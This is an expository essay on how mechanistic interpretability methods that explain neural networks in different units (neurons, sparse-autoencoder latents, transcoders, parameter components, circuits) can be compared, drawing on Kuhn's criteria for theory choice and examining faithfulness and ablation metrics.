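# Criteria for comparing interpretability methods that explain neural networks in different units

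## The units in which interpretability methods explain a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers usually divide the network into parts, find out what each part does, and describe how the parts work together, but they disagree about what the parts are. Some study single neurons, some study patterns that a second network has learned to pick out of the first, and some divide up the network's weights. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an analysis with the wrong units is bound to fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and to state precisely what they want to explain, which philosophers call the explanandum. It might be a model's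 answers on one task, or the activity of one layer on all kinds of text.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In each layer, several attention heads first work in parallel to move information between positions. At a given token, a head distributes attention weights over the tokens so far and copies information from those with the largest weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function's results are the outputs of the MLP's neurons. Heads and MLPs add their results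 to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, and the model turns the final total into a probability for every possible next token.

The entries of the matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they differ from input to input. The small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has about 67 million weights and four layers, each with six heads and 3,072 neurons.

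### Neurons and heads

Neurons and attention heads are the obvious units, since they are already part of the network's design. A method that uses them takes in the network and a collection of inputs, and returns a list of neurons or heads with a description of what each one responds to and does. Researchers check these descriptions mainly by ablation, which means removing a part, or replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many texts, and seeing what changes. *SMolLM* (2026), a study of very small models that generate molecules, includes an example from a model with four heads, which it applies in eight successive passes. Ablating one head on the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points and did not change two other kinds of chemical error. A smaller model in the same study had no such head, and the effect came from different heads in different training runs.

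Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers first hoped that individual neurons and attention heads would serve as the basic units, but these proved insufficient. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to polysemanticity.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A network may need to represent far more properties of its input than it has neurons, and it can do so if each property gets a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three properties with the vectors (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The first neuron reacts to all three properties and the second to two of them, so both are polysemantic. A later part of the network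 can still distinguish the properties by taking the inner product of the activations with each direction. If only one property is present, the result is 1 for the right direction and −½ for the other two, and setting negative results to zero removes the false readings. If two properties are present, they interfere, and both readings drop to ½. Superposition therefore works best when few properties are present in any one input. If the hypothesis is right, the units worth studying are directions that researchers cannot find by examining neurons one at a time.

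### Learned units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) credits the theory of superposition with motivating the method. An SAE takes in the activation vector x from one place in the network and returns a list f of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it rebuilds x as closely as it can:

f = σ(Ex + b),  x̂ = Df + d

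Here E and D are matrices, b and d are vectors, and σ is a function whose output is never negative. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where the first term is the reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty on activity in f, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Each entry of f is a latent, which is active on an input when it is above zero. Each latent has its own column of D, which is a direction in activation space. The researcher chooses the number of latents. For example, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on a single layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

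A person interprets a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active and giving it a label. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent in GPT-2 small that is active on text inside quotation marks and raises the probability of tokens that close the quotation. Researchers often call latents "features", although they disagree about what that word means.

A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE with a different target. It takes in the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the vector y that leaves it, so the error term becomes ‖y − ŷ‖². It therefore approximates a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the network. One advantage, which Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, is that the direct connection between two latents is the same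 for every input, unlike connections that run through the original MLP. The first latent's direct contribution to the later one is its activation times a number that depends only on the two latents' weights. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP at a time, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the output of several layers. In both cases the researcher is studying a substitute. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the substitute has a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the network's own weights.

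Their own method starts from the weights. Parameter decomposition takes in the trained matrices and returns parameter components, which are vectors in weight space that add up to the network's weights, each meant to implement one mechanism. In practice Bushnaq and colleagues split every matrix W into rank-one pieces, or subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent responds to a single direction (v) in the incoming activations and writes along a single direction (u) in the output. Training favours a split in which few subcomponents matter on any one input. For a four-layer model, it left about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which about 205 mattered at an average token.

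Circuits are made up of other units. A circuit method takes a behaviour and a set of nodes, which may be neurons, heads, latents or subcomponents, and returns a small subgraph of nodes and connections that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. Knowing that a method finds circuits therefore doesn't tell us which units it uses. In one version of the experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, the nodes come from 425,984 SAE latents across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. The usual test of a circuit sets every node outside it to that node's average activation and checks whether the network still produces the behaviour.

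Methods that explain a network in terms of causal variables start with an algorithm that the researcher supplies, such as a short program that counts open brackets. The method matches each quantity in the algorithm to some part of the network's internal state. If the match is right, copying that part of the state from one input's run into another's should change the network's output exactly as changing the count would change the program's output. The matching part can include several components. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) describes higher-level abstractions that treat a group of components as one causal node.

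### Closing a bracket, told twice

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) traces how a network completing a Python list predicts either ] or ]], depending on whether the list is inside another list. The researchers trained the network under a constraint that sets most weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The token [ first sets some entries of the residual stream that mark it as an opening bracket. In layer 2, an attention head averages this mark over all the tokens so far, which gives a measure of nesting depth. In layer 4, a second head gives a positive output only when the depth is high enough, and that output makes the model predict ]]. The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four edges, and the explanation mostly describes what the two attention heads do.

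Ge and colleagues give a similar explanation of GPT-2 small in terms of latents. One latent is active on tokens inside square brackets, and more strongly at deeper levels of nesting. In the first MLP, a latent for [ raises its activation and a latent for ] lowers it. In this explanation, the bracket latent serves as the model's indicator for "inside square brackets", and attention heads are needed only to explain how a bracket's effect reaches other tokens.

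### When two accounts compete

Two accounts are rivals when they explain the same thing in the same network in different units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two such accounts of how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continues phrases such as "The parents" with a verb in the right number. One set of circuits was built from MLP neurons and the other from SAE latents, and both were scored with the same ablation tests. Earlier comparisons had favoured the latents. The paper closed the gap by measuring neurons in the middle of the MLP instead of at its output, and by using a better method to rank nodes by their effect. About 200 neurons then came close to a perfect score. This weakens the case against neurons, at least for simple grammatical tasks.

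Other accounts, including the two bracket stories, seem to conflict but explain different things. Gao and colleagues explain a choice between two tokens in a specially trained network, while Ge and colleagues explain why a latent in GPT-2 small is active, so either account could be wrong without affecting the other. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, explain why code models produce the wrong number of closing parentheses. In CodeLlama-7b they found a head that favours the right number almost every time, while the full model, whose less reliable parts add noise, averages 96%. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) describes an unreliable head, which promotes two closing parentheses however many the code needs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the statistical term "estimand" for the exact quantity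 that would answer a study's question, and they warn that "feature" and "circuit" stand for different estimands in different papers. Papers that share these words can therefore seem to disagree when they do not.

One account may also describe the other's units at a coarser level, so that both can be true. When Ge and colleagues traced how the opening-bracket latent acts on the inside-brackets latent, an average of 83.8% of the contribution passed through a single attention head. One can say that this head carries bracket information forward, or list the latents whose information it carries. Nesting depth, treated as a causal variable, would similarly be a coarser description of the heads that compute it. For such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated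 what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. A bracket-counting procedure belongs to the algorithmic level, and the matrix multiplications that carry it out belong to the implementation level.

Whether two sets of units fit together in this way has to be checked in each case. Bushnaq and colleagues report that their attention subcomponents typically span several heads, so the subcomponents do not simply subdivide the heads. Two sets of units can also be partly the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 published transcoders and finds many latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. In late layers, these latents account for roughly half of all latent activity, and to that extent an explanation in terms of transcoder latents is the same as one in terms of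 neurons.

Where they differ, which does better depends on the test. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders rebuild an MLP's output more accurately. The most active neurons, with a small learned correction, better preserve the model's predictions. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as latents when judged on their strongest activations, but clearly harder when judged over their whole range. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that produce the closing > in "< u , v >". Selecting with a lenient ablation test gave a graph of 14 subcomponents, which failed completely under a stricter test. Selecting with the stricter test gave a much larger graph.

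Some tests also favour methods designed to do well on them. SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, so ranking methods by that error gives SAEs an advantage over methods with other aims. It is easy to agree that a good account should be accurate, simple and fruitful, three of the criteria that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed for scientific theories. But to apply these criteria to neurons and latents, someone has to choose a numerical measure for each criterion. This leaves open which tests could show that one account is better than another, and whether those tests are fair to both.

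## Kuhn's criteria and their translation into formulas

Kuhn set out his list in a lecture of 1973, in reply to critics of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. The book describes how scientists abandon one theory for another, and it argues that no proof can settle such a decision. Some critics concluded that Kuhn had reduced theory choice to mob psychology. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, answered that scientists do share standards for a good theory. He named five, without claiming that the list was complete:

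- Accuracy: the theory's consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related parts of nature.
- Scope: its consequences reach far beyond the observations it was first designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem isolated and confused.
- Fruitfulness: it discloses new phenomena, or unnoticed relationships among known ones.

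### Why the criteria leave room for disagreement

Each criterion is imprecise, so people can reasonably differ over how to apply it. Kuhn's example is whether Copernicus's astronomy, with the sun at the centre, was simpler than Ptolemy's, with the earth at the centre. Predicting a planet's position took about the same amount of calculation in either system. But to explain only the general pattern of the motions, such as why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Copernicus's system was therefore simpler only in the second sense. Kuhn adds that this sense was not the most natural one for working astronomers, although it mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo.

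The criteria also conflict with one another. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted physics of falling stones and water pumps required a stationary earth. Even accuracy alone can favour each of two theories in different respects. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which chemists had hardly attempted with the phlogiston theory. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which of these successes mattered more. Interpretability researchers face a similar decision over Shabalin and Piotrowski's split result for transcoders and neurons.

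Kuhn concluded that the criteria function "not as rules, which determine choice, but values, which influence it". Two scientists can accept all five criteria, choose different theories, and both be reasonable. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* (Norton, 2012) quotes Kuhn's conclusion to attack it. Elsewhere Kuhn wrote that there is "no neutral algorithm" for theory choice. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, he probably meant that there are many algorithms and none is privileged. The philosopher Samir Okasha has used Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to argue that there may be no algorithm at all.

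The same paper partly answers the problem of imprecision. Scientists who find that they mean different things by "simple" can treat each meaning as a separate criterion, and they then disagree only about how much each one matters. This seems right, and it fairly describes what happens when interpretability researchers replace a word such as "simple" with a formula. The formula is precise, but researchers still have to defend choosing it over the alternatives.

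### Three strengths of neutrality

A criterion can be neutral between two explanations in three increasingly strong senses. It is *shared* if supporters of both explanations accept that it counts. It is *uniform* if researchers also measure it in the same way for both explanations, on the same kind of data. It is *impersonal* if, in addition, the person applying it has no choices that could change the ranking.

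In the astronomical case, simplicity was a shared criterion because both sides could accept it. The number of circles was a uniform and impersonal measure of simplicity, since anyone who counted would get the same answer. Simplicity itself was not impersonal, because an astronomer who measured the labour of calculation instead would have found the two systems tied. People can therefore dispute the decision to use a formula even when the formula is impersonal.

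An ablation test may reach only the middle level. It is uniform because a researcher can run the same test on neurons and on latents, but it is not impersonal if the ranking depends on whether the researcher sets removed parts to zero or to their average value.

### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, make the most direct attempt to turn philosophical criteria into measures for interpretability. One reason they give is that two research teams studying networks trained on the same algorithmic task produced two explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms.

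The framework combines Kuhn's criteria with criteria from three other philosophical accounts of explanation. On a Bayesian account, an explanation is better the more probable it makes the evidence. The physicist David Deutsch asks that an explanation be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily change its details and keep its predictions. On a nomological account, which goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, an explanation should appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the resulting properties explanatory virtues. To make these virtues impersonal in the sense used above, they give most of them a formula, so that there is a "consistent and canonical way to compute each virtue".

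An explanation must meet four conditions before its virtues count. It must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network and not, for example, the procedure for sampling text from it. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to real entities within the model. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it traces a step-by-step chain from cause to result instead of citing a correlation or a law. It must also be falsifiable, meaning its predictions can be tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that falls off a desk "because the aether pushed the bottle" and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation describes a causal chain but is not ontic, because there is no aether.

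The ontic condition causes trouble when rival explanations use different units. Both sides may accept its wording, but they would apply it differently because part of their dispute is whether a transcoder's latents are real entities within the model. Bushnaq and colleagues, who object that a transcoder is a substitute for the network, could use the condition to exclude the transcoder's latents before anyone had compared them with parameter components.

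### The formulas

In the formulas, E is an explanation, x_T is the data that researchers used to build it, and x_I is data that became available only later. P(x | E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the data x. Accuracy and fruitfulness are then the same calculation on different data:

Accuracy(E) = P(x_T | E),  Fruitfulness(E) = P(x_I | E)

If an explanation gives probability 0.9 to what the network does on each of ten prompts, and treats the prompts as independent, its accuracy is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare accuracy to a model's performance on its training data and fruitfulness to its performance on a test set. They also count usefulness in practical tasks as a kind of fruitfulness, though the formula does not include it.

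Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three measures of simplicity, and lower is better for each. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation. Conciseness is its description length, the number of bits needed to state it given some background theory. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and that counting gives an intricate object the same weight as a trivial one. Description length depends on the background theory, and no general procedure can find the shortest program. They call the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question and do not choose among the three.

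Unification, their version of Kuhn's scope, measures how far an explanation ties separate observations together:

Unification(E) = the expected value of log [ P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …) ]

The numerator is the probability of all the observations together, and the denominator is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose that, according to an explanation, one nesting signal controls both whether a certain head is active and whether the model predicts ]]. Each happens half the time, and they always happen together. The probability of seeing both is ½ and the product of their separate probabilities is ¼, so the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit. If the explanation instead made the two events independent, the result would be 0. A related measure, co-explanation, uses the same ratio for the data actually observed, whereas unification averages over possible data.

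An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Accuracy(E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity. "Local" refers to other explanations that one could reach with a few edits. Suppose someone adds a special case to an explanation to cover some awkward observations. If the addition takes 10 bits to state and improves the log-accuracy by 6 bits, hv falls by 4 and the addition was not worth making. If the log-accuracy improves by 15 bits, hv rises by 5, so the original explanation was not hard to vary. The formula therefore fixes an exchange rate in which one bit of accuracy is worth one bit of simplicity. Kuhn thought that scientists could reasonably disagree about exactly this kind of trade-off.

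### Where the formulas and the ideas come apart

The formulas leave out some of what Kuhn meant. His consistency criterion includes agreement with accepted theories in neighbouring fields, the part that counted against Copernicus. The framework's consistency condition covers only contradictions within an explanation, although its separate term for prior probability, P(E | B), where B is the background theory, could partly account for agreement with other theories. Kuhn's simplicity is the power to bring order to isolated phenomena, which is closer to unification than to any of the three simplicity measures.

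The unification formula also gives a score of 0 to any explanation that predicts every observation with certainty. A complete explanation of a circuit might do this, because a network with fixed weights computes the same activations each time it processes the same prompt. Every probability is then 1, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. An explanation that derives a hundred observations from one mechanism therefore gets the same score as a list of a hundred separate facts. To get a higher score, one would have to treat the prompts as unknown and measure how the observations vary together across them, which the formula does not specify.

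Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test case raises a similar problem. What they call the straightforward explanation of a network is a record of every calculation it performs. They judge it accurate and precise, because it is a complete representation of the model, but neither simple nor fruitful, because it makes no novel predictions. Yet anyone with this record can run the calculation on new inputs and predict the outputs perfectly, which gives the highest possible value of P(x_I | E). Their judgement is more sensible than the formula, because a copy of the network discloses nothing new in Kuhn's sense. Prediction on new data is therefore not enough to capture fruitfulness.

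Deutsch's idea is also difficult to formalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt his example of a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves for her absent daughter. Replacing the characters would change none of the myth's predictions, whereas the explanation based on the tilt of the earth's axis has no such interchangeable details. But replacing one name with another of the same length leaves accuracy and length unchanged, so hv stays the same. If a local maximum allows ties, the interchangeable names do not count against the myth, but if it does not, a good explanation is also disqualified whenever one of its symbols can be renamed.

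### Accuracy when the data differ

The accuracy formula is the one that matters most for comparing units, and it works only if both explanations predict the same data. An SAE rebuilds the activations of one layer, while a circuit is usually meant to account for the model's outputs. For the circuit, x_T might be the tokens that the model predicts, and P(x_T | E) is an ordinary probability between 0 and 1. For the SAE, x_T is a set of vectors. To turn its reconstruction error into a probability, a researcher has to assume some distribution of errors. With normally distributed errors of variance s², the result for one vector x of n numbers is

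log P(x | E) = −‖x − x̂‖² / 2s² − (n/2) log(2πs²)

This is a probability density, so its value depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation and the typical error double, the SAE's quality stays the same, but the log density falls by one bit per dimension, or 768 bits per token for a layer with 768 dimensions. The shift is the same for every SAE on that layer, so researchers can still rank those SAEs against each other, but they cannot meaningfully compare the log density with a circuit's score on output tokens. An SAE also takes x as its input, so x̂ is hardly a prediction of x unless one also counts the information in the latents.

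One remedy is to replace the original activations in the network with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the model performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list this as an alternative measure of an SAE's accuracy. It makes the outputs the common data, but it also changes what the SAE has to explain. They cite earlier work which found that some latents help to reconstruct the activations but have little effect on the model's performance.

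In their companion paper on the philosophy of interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour yet another choice of data. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which the explanation also gives the right intermediate activations at each layer. They regard explanatory faithfulness as the goal of mechanistic interpretability. An SAE trained on a single layer does not describe the other layers, and a circuit tested only on outputs may have the wrong intermediate steps. Accuracy is thus a shared criterion, but both sides apply it in the same way only once they agree on what is to be explained. Arora and colleagues' comparison of neurons with latents met this requirement.

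### The ratings of four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate methods and do not calculate the formulas for any pair of rival explanations. They use a rubric to grade how well each method takes each virtue into account, with three grades for most virtues. A method can therefore get a good grade for accuracy because its users try to maximise accuracy, even if its explanations are poor. The ratings also cannot separate two explanations from the same method, such as the two incompatible mechanisms.

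Clustering, the simplest of the four methods, sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats the model's behaviour on a typical member as a guide to the rest. It gets the lowest grade on the causal-mechanistic condition because a grouping does not explain how the network produces its output. Under the framework's definition, clustering therefore does not give valid mechanistic explanations. SAEs get the middle grade because they describe a part of the network that could belong to a longer causal explanation. Circuits get the top grade on this condition but do badly on unification. Researchers tend to study one circuit at a time, and the method does not particularly favour explanations that use the same components for two related tasks. None of the four methods does well on general laws.

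Compact proofs come out best overall. This approach turns an explanation into a proof that the model performs at least at a certain level, and judges the explanation by how tight that guarantee is and how little compute it takes to check the proof. Its design therefore rewards both accuracy and simplicity. However, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, it is a way of evaluating explanations that other methods have produced. It does not supply units of its own, so its good grades are not evidence in favour of neurons, latents or any other unit.

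The grades depend on judgement, and some could easily have been different. On the simplicity criterion, methods that use description length or Kolmogorov complexity get the top grade, and those that count entities get the middle grade. Ordinary SAEs count active latents and the MDL-SAE variant uses description length, so they deserve different grades, but they share a column in the table. SAEs get the middle grade for being hard to vary, although the accompanying discussion describes some latents as effectively free parameters and criticises researchers for enlarging the dictionary without clear justification. A stricter reader might have given SAEs the lowest grade, which is for methods whose explanations are easy to alter without losing predictive power.

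Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the rubric makes the ratings reproducible and bases them on consistent criteria instead of subjective preferences, but they do not report asking anyone else to apply it. Phrases such as "moderate emphasis" and "limited effort" leave much to the rater's judgment. Until several researchers have rated the same methods independently and compared their results, it seems best to treat the table as the informed opinion of two specialists.

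### Do the virtues point to the truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a reliable indicator of truth. By this definition, calling simplicity a virtue implies that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. They do not argue for this at length and refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler.

Schindler's main argument, in *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018), is that a theory which has all the standard virtues, and which many scientists have embraced, is likely to be true. He calls it the no-virtue-coincidence argument. It is meant to overcome the base-rate problem, which arises if nearly all the theories scientists might consider are false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one theory in a thousand is true, and that the true theory has a certain virtue, as do 10% of the false ones. About 100 false theories then have the virtue too, so a theory with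 it is only about 1% likely to be true. But if there are five such virtues and they occur independently among false theories, only one false theory in 100,000 has all five, and a theory with all five is about 99% likely to be true.

The main doubt about such arguments is whether the virtues indicate truth. A review of *Theoretical Virtues in Science* explains that an anti-realist can accept that scientists prefer simple theories and reply that simple theories are just easier to work with. On that view, only consistency and agreement with the evidence are signs of truth, and the other virtues are practical conveniences. Norton similarly complains that Kuhn never shows that his criteria lead towards the truth. Norton thinks this is easy to show for consistency, since an inconsistent theory must contain at least one false statement, and fairly easy for accuracy. He thinks simplicity is a useful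 guide only where it stands in for particular background facts.

Even if Schindler is right, his argument does little to help choose between units. It applies to a theory that has all the virtues, whereas in the difficult cases in interpretability, one explanation is more accurate and the other is simpler. The framework's virtues are also not independent, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. Hard-to-varyness, for instance, combines accuracy and complexity, so treating it as further evidence would count the same evidence twice.

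Norton's view suggests the more specific question of whether trained networks are simple in the sense that a given measure assumes. A preference for explanations with few active latents makes sense if networks represent only a few properties of any one input, which is an empirical claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume more broadly that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and they call this a conjecture. Interpretability researchers, unlike astronomers, can build small networks whose algorithm they already know, and could use them to check how often the more virtuous of two explanations is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite benchmarks of this kind but do not use them to test whether the virtues are reliable.

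## Accuracy as reproducing the model's behaviour

Researchers usually test an explanation's accuracy by substituting it for the part of the network it describes. They replace a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, or remove everything outside a circuit, and compare the outputs with those of the intact model. Both tests can produce a percentage, but a score of 90% measures something different for an SAE than for a circuit.

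### Reconstruction error and loss recovered

The simplest score for an SAE is its reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many tokens. To remove the effect of scale, researchers often divide it by the error they would get from always guessing the mean activation x̄:

normalised error = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that does no better than the mean scores 1.

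Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, but some directions may affect the network's output more than others. Suppose the activation x is (3, 4), and one SAE reconstructs it as (3, 3) and another as (2, 4). Both have a squared error of 1. If the later layers use only the first number, (3, 3) leaves the output unchanged, while (2, 4) may change it.

Researchers therefore also splice x̂ into the network in place of x, run the remaining layers, and measure the model's loss. The loss is the average of −log P(correct next token), so lower is better. They then compare it with the loss when they ablate x altogether:

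loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

In an invented example, the original model has a loss of 3.0, the SAE raises it to 3.3, and setting x to zero raises it to 10.0. The loss recovered is 6.7/7.0, or 96%. If the researcher instead replaces x with its mean, which gives a loss of 5.0, the same SAE recovers only 1.7/2.0, or 85%. In both cases the SAE raises the loss by 0.3, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a quarter, and a score of 96% makes that drop easy to overlook.

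The score also depends on where in the network the replacement is made. Removing a single MLP usually does much less harm than removing the whole residual stream. Suppose removing the MLP raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, and putting a transcoder in its place gives 3.1. The transcoder recovers 80%, a lower score than the SAE's, although it raises the loss by only a third as much. Anyone comparing the two should therefore look at the losses themselves.

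A dictionary that copied x would recover all of the loss and explain nothing, so these scores mean little without a measure of simplicity. Joshi and colleagues add that a low reconstruction error shows that the latents form a sparse description of the activations, but not that they correspond to a unique set of concepts.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The standard tests for circuits come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. For example, if a text says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The circuit for this task has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

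The circuit's score is based on the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the number a model gives a token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. Let F be the average logit difference over many sentences. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit C with its mean over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This mean preserves whatever is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes the information about which name is repeated. They did not change the MLPs. Removing all the MLPs after the first stops the model from doing the task, so the circuit's score depends partly on components that the explanation does not cover.

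Faithfulness is the gap between the circuit and the model:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still omit much of what the model uses. If a model has two parallel routes to the same answer, a circuit containing just one of them reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Completeness is a test for such omissions. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and from the full model should have similar results, which makes this quantity small:

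|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

If K is the only route in the circuit, removing it disables the circuit, but the model can still use its other route. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed the main heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Hu and colleagues point out that the amount of compensation varies across inputs, so the effect of an ablation depends on how the remaining parts respond as well as on the part removed.

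Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads and found only small gaps. But adding nodes to K one at a time, to make the gap as large as possible, produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

Minimality is a test for unnecessary parts. For every node v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other nodes for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

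|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Every node passed, but the bar was low, as some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that make the right answer less likely. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the full one. But removing parts at random quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

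### The same circuit under other ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such scores depend on how the experimenter designs the ablation. They listed six design choices, including what to remove, what to replace it with and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

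One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a head's output for every later component that receives it, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. This left in place every connection between heads in the circuit, including any missing from their explanation.

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit and reported its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Ablating edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies best matches the original claim, and it gave a median well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Replacing activations with those from another sentence instead of a mean gave lower scores, though for edges the difference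 was not statistically significant. Ablating every token position also lowered scores, and using more sentences to compute the mean raised them.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they reversed the order. On a few individual prompts, the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent.

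Miller and colleagues argue that no single one of these methods is the correct one, using a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a program called Tracr compiled it from source code. The transformer calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems irrelevant, but setting it to zero removes the positions and breaks the computation. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position is part of the task. Earlier researchers had counted it as part of the true circuit, so three automatic search methods seemed to fail when they did not find it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the search methods, which had ablated nodes, to work on edges as the third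 already did. When they used the same ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what is being explained. With zero ablation, a circuit for the name task must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, whereas with mean ablation it only needs to include what makes the model pick the right name.

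### What later studies found

The extreme scores on single prompts now look less worrying. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a version of faithfulness that measures how the output changes between two prompts with different right answers, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". If m is the full model's preference for a singular verb over a plural one, and m_C is the circuit's, then

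faithfulness = [m_C(book) − m_C(books)] / [m(book) − m(books)]

A score of 1 is perfect. For one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges was off by only 0.27, while larger circuits were off by as much as 80. Wu and colleagues found that very bad scores usually occurred where the full model barely responded to the change, which made the denominator close to zero. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They used their own automatically discovered circuits, but division by small numbers probably also explains many of Miller and colleagues' outliers. It does not explain why scores change with the ablation.

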